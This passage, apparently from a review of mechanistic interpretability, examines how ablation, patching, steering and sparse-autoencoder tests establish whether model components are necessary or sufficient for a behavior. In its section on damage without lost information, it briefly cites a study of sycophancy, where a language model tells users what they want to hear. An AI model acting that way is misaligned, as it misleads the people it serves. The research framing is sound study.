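A connection can be among those 20 in the animacy study without handling animacy itself. One of the highest-ranked runs from the input to the first feed-forward layer, which contributes little directly to the choice between people and things. Later feed-forward layers contribute much more. The two kinds of verb are also already distinguishable in the vectors that enter the first layer. The connection therefore neither creates the distinction nor makes the decision. Corrupting it does so much damage because later components compute from what it delivers.

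The same thing happens on a larger scale in the vision-language models. Patching any single head in the image-processing part had almost no effect, while patching that part's entire output restored 98 to 100 percent of the answer. The image-processing part supplies the information about where the objects are, spread over many heads. Gemma's one indispensable head in the language part relays this information.

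Whether a part that provides general support counts as necessary can depend on where the experimenter ablates. In the protein model, the early feed-forward layers seemed unimportant when the researchers zeroed components only at the hidden position. When they did so at every position, the feed-forward layers in layers 1, 2 and 4 turned out to be necessary. These layers build the vectors that L6H8 reads from and the vector it uses to form its query.

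Another sign that parts provide shared support is that different behaviors need the same ones. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two human language disorders. In the 13 cases where both searches succeeded on the same model and task, the two sets shared a median of 54 percent of their heads.

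### Damage without lost information

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) gives a clear example of a part that seems vital but carries nothing specific to the input. Some image models have register tokens, extra positions that correspond to no part of the image. Zeroing them in one model, DINOv3, lowered its image classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 percent. Replacing them with averages, matched random noise or registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0 or 62.1 percent. The model needs plausible values in the registers, but they don't have to come from the image being classified. By contrast, replacing the token that summarizes the whole image with an average was as harmful as zeroing it, and accuracy fell to 0.1 percent.

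Parodi and colleagues compare this to studies of brain lesions, where damage spreads through connected circuits and makes a function look more localized than it is.

Zeroing a head removes its average output as well as its response to the input, so *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that removing the head completely harms the model. If zeroing a head does great harm but replacing its output with its average does little, the network relies on that average much more than on the head's response to the particular input. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), found such a head. It had the largest effect of any head in its layer when zeroed, but its average output could replace its actual output, and its specificity ratio was only about 0.30. The two heads with the strongest signal specific to sycophancy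 had ratios of roughly 8 to 12.

The animacy result is harder to explain away in this way because its ablations used values from the matched sentence. Later layers still received a plausible verb, but of the wrong kind, so most of the damage must come from losing the contrast between the two verbs.

### Controls for general damage

The usual control removes random components instead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much this control leaves unanswered. GPT-2 small had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most harm on half of the examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats per head, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws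 in either comparison did as much harm.

But removing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems, by about 0.27. The drops on the two tasks differed by 0.139, which wasn't clearly more than for random heads (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). These heads matter more than others, but Huang could not show that they matter specifically for copying. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed this test.

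GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so ablation could not lower its accuracy, and the damage was visible only in the log-probabilities. Huang also found that a common way of coding the ablation erases part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed all its heads together, instead of removing one head. The five heads this method ranked as most important included none of the correct five.

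Whether a group of components looks essential can depend on which random components serve as the control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1 percent of the measured effect. The group was so large that any control with the same number of heads in each layer had to overlap with it. Removing one such control, which shared 222 heads with the group, destroyed 90.5 percent of the effect, so the group looked ordinary by comparison. It looked essential when compared with a control of equal size drawn only from the remaining heads, whose removal destroyed 2.9 percent.

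Testing an ablated model on other tasks is more informative, especially when a second ablation is tested for the reverse effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons selected for language tasks. Performance fell by 20.4 percent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent on tasks in other domains. The models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. Ablating neurons selected for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Since each ablation spared what the other damaged, general damage can't explain both results. The verb-transformation components in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) failed a similar check because removing them lowered accuracy on every task, to as little as 62 to 73 percent.

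If an ablation harms everything, a researcher can still compare it with other ablations that do the same amount of overall harm. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends making this comparison and varying how much of the network is removed.

None of these controls shows that a necessary part is sufficient. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed two heads from Llama-3.1-8B, and performance on a set of math word problems fell by 35 percent. Removing the top five heads for a task left general language ability largely intact. This is good evidence that the damage is specific, but it doesn't show that the heads can do arithmetic.

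### Two scores for the same heads

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, calculated sufficiency and necessity scores for heads in five language models. The models worked through logic puzzles step by step, and at each step had to select premises, decide when to stop selecting, and choose a rule. Both scores are the logit difference between the clean and the corrupted choice, rescaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. Sufficiency is measured after denoising and necessity after noising, so a low necessity score means the model needs the heads.

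For each decision, restoring about 3 percent of the heads at the position just before the choice recovered nearly all of the logit difference for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60 to 85 percent for deciding when to stop. Corrupting the same heads largely removed the choice. Heads that read the facts and rules from the puzzle mostly scored weakly on both tests, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to redundancy.

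The scores agree partly because of how the heads were selected. Nguyen and colleagues ranked heads only by sufficiency, then measured both scores on the top of that list. A head that is one of several required inputs restores little when patched in alone, so it would rank low and might never be tested for necessity. The study therefore can't show where a ranking by necessity would differ. The jet classifier gives some idea of the difference. Among its six circuit heads, L1H3 ranks second by ablation and fifth by denoising, while L3H3 ranks sixth by ablation and second by denoising, although the doubts about those denoising scores apply here too.

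Nguyen and colleagues' controls support a fairly specific role for the heads. When they zeroed the heads for all three decisions, the accuracy of reasoning steps on their synthetic puzzles fell close to zero, far lower than when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. One model, phi-4, still wrote its steps in the right format and added each new conclusion to its list of known facts, but the conclusions were wrong. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell noticeably, but less. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing itself may account for some of the damage.

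### Is the behavior spread out, or is the test too harsh?

Nguyen and colleagues found that 3 percent of the heads were sufficient, while Stöhr and colleagues needed at least 71 percent. The two studies used different tasks, but they also used different tests. In the logic puzzles, the other heads kept running on a corrupted prompt and could still process the format and most of the rules. In the keep-only test on images, each of the other heads output one average for image tokens and another for text tokens, so it could no longer pass on the content of the question.

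Patching Gemma's top-ranked head into a run on the swapped image restored the answer completely, with a recovery score of 1.0. But when that head was kept and everything else was replaced with its average, the model did not produce the answer at all. The head can restore the answer only when the rest of the model is working.

Ranking the heads at random greatly changed the necessity curves but barely changed the keep-only curves, which again rose above 0.5 only with 70 to 100 percent of the heads. A test that gives nearly the same result for the best-ranked heads and for random ones is probably measuring how much of the model must run before it can answer any question. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They also tested only circuits built from the top of one ranking, so a different small set of heads could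 be sufficient.

The animacy circuits are better evidence of a behavior that needs many parts, because they were still large when the replacement values came from matched sentences. But the ranking used approximate scores, so smaller circuits may exist.

One remedy, as in Yao and colleagues' limited keep-only test, is to keep the components that a circuit depends on running. In the protein model, the circuit needed the early feed-forward layers at only two positions, the start of the sequence and the hidden amino acid. It predicted methionine every time when these layers were intact at both positions, and never when they were intact at only one. But the isolated circuit also predicted methionine at 41 percent of later positions, where the full model never does, because the test had removed the circuits that normally outcompete it. A keep-only test restricted to first positions would have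 missed this, so the test should include inputs where the behavior should not occur.

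## Does adding a direction show that the model uses it?

Most of the parts tested so far have been heads, neurons or connections, which the network's architecture defines. But a network can also spread one piece of information over many neurons, so that no single neuron carries it. Many researchers therefore look for features among directions in activation space, where a direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation vector. If h is the activation vector and v is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the value along that direction is

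s = v · h.

A language model might, for example, have a direction along which s is high for positive words and low for negative ones.

### Three ways to change one value

An experimenter can change s and leave the rest of the activation (everything at right angles to v) as it was.

| Intervention | New activation | Value along v afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | h + αv | s + α |
| Patching along the direction | h + (s′ − s)v | s′, the value from another run |
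| Projecting out | h − sv | 0 |

Patching along a direction works like patching a whole component, except that it copies only the activation's value along that direction. Steering and patching test whether a direction is sufficient, and projecting it out tests whether it is necessary.

Only steering requires the experimenter to choose an amount, α. Suppose s ranges from −2 to 2 on ordinary text and the experimenter adds 10. Later layers then receive values between 8 and 12, which never occurred in training, so their response shows little about how they process a value of 2. Patching avoids this problem because the model computed s′ on another input. But the rest of the activation comes from the original input, and s′ may never occur with it in normal use.

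*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns that both steering and ablation can produce activations outside the model's normal range. It recommends testing many prompts and comparing the effects with controls.

### Sentiment and truth

Two 2023 studies set the pattern for later work on directions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction that separates positive from negative text. They used five methods on template sentences such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". Four used only the activations, for example by subtracting the average activation for negative words from the average for positive ones. The fifth, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the direction that changes the model's answer most when patched.

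They then patched along each direction in Pythia-1.4b, using 460 pairs of phrases from real movie reviews. The direction from distributed alignment search flipped the model's prediction in 53.5 percent of cases. The other four flipped it in 12 to 17 percent, and a random direction in 0.6 percent. To test necessity, they projected the sentiment direction out at every token and layer of the larger Pythia-2.8b, on reviews it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Projecting out random directions changed the results by less than 1 percent.

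Sentiment therefore passes both tests fairly well, although the two main numbers come from different models. The direction also doesn't account for the whole effect of patching. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues patched the heads of a sentiment circuit at the adjective and verb. This flipped 97 percent of answers when they copied whole activations, but 58.3 percent when they copied only the value along the sentiment direction. They also steered the model by adding larger and larger negative multiples of the direction, which made its continuations of a positive review steadily more negative. They were wary of this result because steering takes activations out of their usual distribution, and relied on it mainly because it agreed with the patching.

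Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested sufficiency only. They found directions that separate true from false statements in LLaMA-2 models, for example using sentences about which country a city is in. Then they gave the models statements on a different subject, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Their score is

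(P after steering − P for false statements) / (P for true statements − P for false statements),

where P is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. It is 0 if steering has no effect and 1 if the model accepts false statements as confidently as it accepts true ones. They used the same formula with the roles reversed for true statements. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model included these:

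| Source of the direction | Method | False made true | True made false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City statements and their negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two directions classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but one steers the model far better than the other. A direction's classification accuracy therefore doesn't predict how well it steers.

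The third direction came from texts that were neither true nor false and differed only in how probable their last token was. It classified some sets of true and false statements worse than chance, yet it steered the model on false statements almost as well as the first direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because the true Spanish statements are also much more probable than the false ones (a correlation of 0.95). An experimenter who saw only the steering score could easily have labeled this direction "truth".

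Marks and Tegmark kept the steering moderate by scaling each direction so that adding it once to the representation of the average false statement would make their classifier score it like the average true one. But they added the direction at several places in the residual stream, where additions accumulate, so the total shift may have been larger. Because they didn't project the direction out, their experiment doesn't show whether the intact model needs it to judge a statement.

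Later work gives a reason to think models would learn to use such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false. The network first memorized individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions of what came next. A truth direction can therefore be useful to a model, but this doesn't show that the directions used for steering are the useful ones.

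### When steering succeeds for the wrong reason, or fails

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines vectors meant to encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The vectors worked only when they were much larger than the model's natural activation changes, so the researchers compared them with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four others had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector's effect was 0.544, but three vectors built for comparison scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored 0.175, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The Qwen result would look like good evidence of sufficiency if that random vector were the only control.

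Two further checks suggest that steering did not make the model do the task. In the first, the researchers added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. The effect disappeared when the subtraction came early, although it should have persisted if the vector had started a lasting computation. In the second, they changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steered models still partly favored the old word. The vector was therefore partly promoting a particular word rather than the answer it had stood for.

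A failure to steer is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes layers where a concept is present but steering has no effect, because the direction that separates the concept does not line up with anything that reaches the output directly. Steering worked only in late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model. A single vector can also be a poor summary of a concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares a steering vector, which averages the differences within many pairs of examples, with the individual differences. Steering worked less well when these differences pointed in varied directions. The model might still represent the behavior in such a case, but adding one constant vector would be a poor test of that.

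### Testing dictionary features both ways

In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder computes how strongly each entry in the learned dictionary is active on a given input, and a decoder supplies the direction that each entry adds. An experimenter can therefore ablate an entry by setting its strength to zero, or steer with the entry by raising it.

Steering and ablation can easily disagree. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits autoencoders on data where the true features are known. In one autoencoder, the decoder directions matched the true features with a precision of 1.00. But an entry can have the right direction even though the encoder never activates it when the feature is present. Forcing such an entry on would add the right direction and so pass a steering test, while ablating it would do nothing because its activation was already zero. The audit therefore ablates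 and steers with each entry, and divides the intended effect by the average change in all other features. A ratio near 1 means that the intervention changed the intended feature about as much as it changed the others on average.

On real models, ablating a single feature often has little effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chatbots adopt, reports that it rarely changed the behavior the researchers knew the feature was tied to. They think this is because autoencoders split one representation across several features, so the others still carry it when one is ablated, and they steered instead. They acknowledge that steering takes the model out of its normal range. Because they set the amount of steering by convention, they sensibly interpret only the direction and consistency of its effects. But ablating a feature may also do nothing because the feature plays no part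 in the behavior, and steering alone cannot rule that out.

Finer measurements do detect an effect of removing single features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies features that each promote one token. In all eight combinations of model and autoencoder, ablating such a feature lowered its token's logit significantly, and by more than ablating random features of similar strength. In one family of autoencoders, though, the token tended to keep its rank at that layer, which suggests other features also supported it. These results are compatible with the persona study, because a logit can fall measurably without changing what the model writes.

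Some studies ablate and patch whole groups of features. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) selects the features associated with each emotion and runs two tests at each layer. Setting the features to zero tests necessity, scored as the share of correct answers that change to any other emotion. Patching the features tests sufficiency, scored as the share of answers that change to the intended emotion. The sufficiency score is stricter because any kind of damage can make a correct answer wrong, but only a specific change will produce the intended emotion. Effects were generally larger in later layers, as they would be for almost any feature that carries the answer, because fewer layers remain to dilute or undo the change.

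A feature that the model uses may not have a fixed effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can contribute coherently without always raising the same tokens, much as a pointer in a program leads to different values at different times. A test that looks for the same change in every context would miss such a feature.

### A direction that passes both tests

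Using both tests seems like an obvious remedy for the weaknesses of steering. A small example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows that a direction can pass both and still lie off the working path. Their network takes a number x and has three hidden neurons, with values

h = (x, 0, x).

It multiplies these by the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is

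0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first neuron carries x but has an output weight of 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second has a large output weight but is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two neurons and leaves out the third. The value along v is x/√2. If the experimenter patches in the value from another input x′, the change is

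((x′ − x)/√2) · v = ((x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, 0),

and the new activation is

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).

The output is then 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, exactly as if the network had received x′. Projecting v out gives (x/2, −x/2, x), for which the output is −x + x = 0. The direction therefore passes the sufficiency test and the necessity test perfectly, for every pair of inputs. For x = 1 and x′ = 5, the results are:

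| Target of the intervention | After patching | Output | After setting to zero | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

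Patching the first neuron, the second, or both has no effect on the output. Patching along v works because the disconnected first neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch writes half of that difference into the dormant second neuron. The second neuron then has the value 2, which no input could produce.

The example also shows that steering and patching can give different results. Adding 2 to the second neuron raises the output from 1 to 5, so this neuron passes a steering test. It fails the patching and ablation tests because it is 0 on every input, which leaves nothing to copy or remove.

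### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The model uses the order of the two names to decide which one to copy. They searched for a direction that carries this order in the feed-forward neurons of layer 8, and for another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward layer contributes little to the task. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names and measured how far the preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after patching.

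| Patched in layer 8 | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on anything later. The feed-forward direction got most of its effect from this disconnected part. Patching the entire layer slightly helped the model choose the right name, as when patching the first two neurons of the small network did nothing. In the residual stream, the three kinds of patch gave similar results. (Almost every dimension of the stream affects something later, so there "disconnected" means only that the three name mover heads do not read it.)

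They also found a feed-forward direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The search must have created that effect, as with Chang and Bergen's search through a random network.

They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where patching along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to a common way of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This may explain why editing can succeed in layers that don't store the fact. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change a fact, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores it.

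### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the supposed illusions reflect how networks actually spread information over neurons.

Their reading of the small network is easiest to follow by adding a direction at right angles to v, u = (1, −1, 0)/√2. Measured along v, u and the third neuron, the network computes

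x − x + x = x.

The part along v contributes x, the part along u cancels it, and the third neuron contributes another x. On this reading, v is a working part of the network whose effect u normally cancels. Patching v gives x′ − x + x = x′, and removing it leaves −x + x = 0. Makelov and colleagues accept that the small network doesn't settle which reading is right, since rotating the axes gives v the role of the third neuron.

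Wu and colleagues also object to the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether patching along the remainder still has the effect. They apply it to the third neuron, (0, 0, 1). Its remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the effect is left, so the test would reject the one neuron that everyone agrees the model uses to compute its output.

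The 20 percent depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. Wu and colleagues use it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, patching along the remainder gives 5, and the third neuron passes the test. (Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result.) However, v passes too, because the network has a single output and the remainder of any direction that affects it points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, v keeps 40 percent of its effect and looks more genuine than the third neuron. The test can't separate the two in this network with either calculation. It is more informative in a layer with 768 outputs, where different directions can have different remainders.

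The two groups also disagree about how much the GPT-2 result matters. The feed-forward direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7 percent but changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and note that the rate in their own work is often around 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues reply that one component rarely changes an answer by itself, and that three with this effect would reliably change it. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the result on facts. The search used one pair of facts at a time, so it may have found a direction that just returns the other prompt's answer and works for no other pair.

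A direction can be genuine and still have a large disconnected part, as Wu and colleagues argue. But requiring a higher success rate on new examples would not catch the problem in the small network, where patching along v succeeds on every input. The better evidence in GPT-2 comes from patching the whole layer and from the random weights. Patching the whole layer isn't conclusive, since a layer could contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect such directions in every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained real signals that happened to cancel.

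In practice, the two groups agree on searching in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended about 70 percent of the time there and 4 percent among the feed-forward neurons. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position must pass through it. They also recommend confirming any direction by finding which components write to it and read from it. The sentiment direction came from the residual stream, so it is less open to this objection.

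### Restoring a concept that the answer does not depend on

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) ran both tests on the same examples. They showed national flags to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and asked for the country's capital. The model presumably has to recognize the country and then recall its capital. They represented each concept by a set of directions, each corresponding to a word in the model's vocabulary. A word's direction is the change in an activation that most increases the word's score, on average over many inputs. The set for Canada includes directions for "Canadian" and "maple".

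They ran the model on the flag and on a plain gray image, and kept the examples it got right with the flag and wrong with the gray image. If P is the projection onto a concept's directions, the two tests are:

- Necessity: in the flag run, replace Ph with its value from the gray run, and check whether the answer becomes wrong.
- Sufficiency: in the gray run, replace Ph with its value from the flag run, and check whether the answer becomes right.

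Restoring the concept with up to 35 directions for the country recovered about 85 percent of the answers. But the directions were both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent of the examples, so in about 70 percent, writing the country into the gray run produced the right capital, but erasing it from the flag run didn't change the answer. Huang and Wang suggest that other parts of the model also support the original answer. For instance, the flag run may still contain information about the country outside the chosen directions.

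Larger sets of directions for the capital itself, by contrast, recovered nearly every answer, and in most examples where these directions were necessary, they were also sufficient. This result is less informative because the method builds each direction from its effect on a word's score, so restoring the "Ottawa" direction comes close to supplying the answer. The country directions are a better test of reasoning, since the model still has to get from Canada to Ottawa.

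Huang and Wang repeated the country test on nine models from three families, with up to 25 directions. In all three families, the directions were necessary less often in larger models. Sufficiency rose with size in the Gemma and DeepSeek families and fell in Qwen. Larger models may have more ways to reach the same answer. But 25 directions cover a smaller share of a larger model's activation space, so the intervention may have missed more of the information about the country.

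## Can the two tests be combined into one criterion?

In most of Huang and Wang's examples with flags, the directions for a country were sufficient but not necessary. To handle such cases, a researcher who wants a single criterion can reject every part that fails either test, use the disagreement between the tests to work out how parts combine, or adopt a definition under which a replaceable part still counts.

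### Demanding both

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, require circuits to pass both tests. Ablating the circuit must destroy the behavior, and the circuit must still produce the behavior when everything outside it is ablated. They wanted to know whether models handle the form of language, such as verb agreement, separately from reasoning and factual knowledge. Earlier attempts to locate a "language network" inside models had relied on ablation, but Hanna and colleagues object that ablating a few units can harm performance even if many other relevant units have been missed.

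Their search, however, selects circuits by sufficiency. It ranks connections by the estimated effect of corrupting each one, then takes the smallest number of top-ranked connections that reaches a faithfulness of 85 percent. A circuit chosen this way can leave out a duplicate, in which case removing the circuit would leave the behavior intact.

Missing duplicates could also affect their comparison of ten tasks in five models. The median overlap between two circuits for formal tasks was only 15 percent of their combined connections, compared with 11 percent between a formal and a functional circuit. Yet the formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. Interchangeable connections could explain this, because two circuits can perform the same task while sharing few connections.

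*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers trained on Python code with a method meant to make small circuits easier to find. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

They then looked for a circuit for each of 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. They optimized which neurons and channels to keep, with the rest held at their average values, to minimize a combination of circuit size and error. The smallest circuits that reached a fixed error had about one sixteenth as many connections in the sparse model as in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

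The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first feed-forward layer produces two signals at the opening quote. One marks that a quote is there, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the mark to find the opening quote and copies the other signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote.

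The researchers also removed the circuits and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance. They ran this second test partly because mean ablation can remove variation the model relies on. However, sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main result on models trained on simple stories, then asked what the search would find if there was nothing to find. In sentences such as "when Rita went home," the model should continue with "she". Drori instead searched for a circuit that continues with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. (Drori set the other nodes to zero, which usually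 gave smaller circuits than using averages.)

Requiring a circuit to pass both tests would rule out the nonsense circuit, which would fail the ablation test. The intact model does not continue sentences this way, so removing the circuit cannot eliminate that behavior.

Another of Drori's examples is harder to rule out. The model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. The two people in the search prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second person. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it must have used another method. A removal test might not expose the mistake, because removing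 the circuit could disable parts that the real method needs.

A strict necessity requirement can add nodes to a circuit without explaining more about the task. Drori listed the 20 nodes whose ablation did the most harm and found that the circuits omitted many of them. Adding the omitted nodes would make the circuits more complete, but these nodes often had no apparent meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range.

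### What the joint requirement does with duplicates

If a model has two complete copies of a mechanism, neither copy passes both tests. Suppose the toy network gets a second version of A, so that the behavior requires (A1 OR A2) AND (B1 OR B2). The circuit {A1, B1} produces the behavior, but removing that circuit leaves {A2, B2}, which also produces the behavior. The same is true of every other sufficient two-part circuit.

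Any three of the four parts pass both tests. For example, {A1, A2, B1} is sufficient, and removing it leaves only B2. The smallest circuits that satisfy the joint requirement therefore contain both versions of one job and one version of the other. There are four such circuits, and nothing about the network favors one over another. A researcher who requires the score to fall to 0 after removal must include all four parts.

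A similar problem came up in the weight-sparse models, where one circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by tracking how deeply the list is nested. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write the depth to the same channel. Silencing layer 3's contribution raised the model's error by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's raised the error by only 0.0007. The researchers judged layer 3 to be redundant, so they left it out and strengthened layer 2 to compensate, which makes the circuit easier to understand. But removing only the layer 2 part might leave enough of the depth signal for the behavior to survive, so the trimmed circuit needs its own removal test.

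### Reading the disagreement

Chen and colleagues, whose work on AND and OR arrangements came up earlier, use the disagreement between tests to sort connections. They run one search by noising and another by denoising, then compare the two circuits:

- A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate.
- A connection that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.
- A connection that both find is additive.

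Here a gate is a component together with the connections that feed it. The rule follows from the pattern described earlier, in which noising one input at a time detects the inputs of an AND gate and denoising detects those of an OR gate.

Chen and colleagues derive which connections the smallest circuits need. They use "complete" to mean removal completeness, so removing the circuit should make the model lose as much of the behavior as possible.

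| Type of gate | Smallest faithful circuit | Smallest complete circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | every connection | one connection per gate |
| OR | one connection per gate | every connection |
| Additive | every connection | every connection |

A faithful circuit must include every input to an AND gate, because the gate needs all of them to work. A complete circuit needs only one, because removing one input breaks the gate. For an OR gate, faithfulness requires only one input, while completeness requires all of them. A circuit that is as faithful and as complete as possible must therefore include every connection of every gate, even duplicates.

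The derivation assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, as Chen and colleagues state in an earlier version of the paper. It can fail when one gate feeds another. In the original toy network, the behavior needs A AND (B1 OR B2), and removing A alone destroys it. If we record only whether the behavior is present, the smallest complete circuit is {A}, so a complete circuit doesn't have to include every connection of the OR gate.

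### Testing the method on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tried their method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the indirect object task, completing a date with a later year, and making pronouns such as "themselves" agree with the subject. They adapted three search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, edge attribution patching estimates every connection's effect from gradients, and edge pruning uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. For ACDC, the combined search adds a connection's noising and denoising effects and keeps the connection if the sum passes a threshold. It takes at most about twice as long as the original search.

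To check the labels, they ablated one or both connections in pairs that feed the same component. The table gives the component's remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

| Connections left intact | AND | OR | Additive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| only the second | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| only the first | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

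The numbers match the labels closely, partly because Chen and colleagues used noising and denoising effects to assign the labels. If corrupting one input greatly reduces performance and restoring one barely improves it, the numbers will necessarily resemble those in the AND column.

More independent evidence comes from the roles of the heads in the indirect object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had already described. Chen and colleagues found that AND gates typically combined inputs from heads with different roles. For instance, some heads that continue repeated sequences needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, as expected if those heads can replace each other.

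The combined search also found more complete circuits. The table shows the model's accuracy on the indirect object task after Chen and colleagues removed a circuit of 1,000 connections. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
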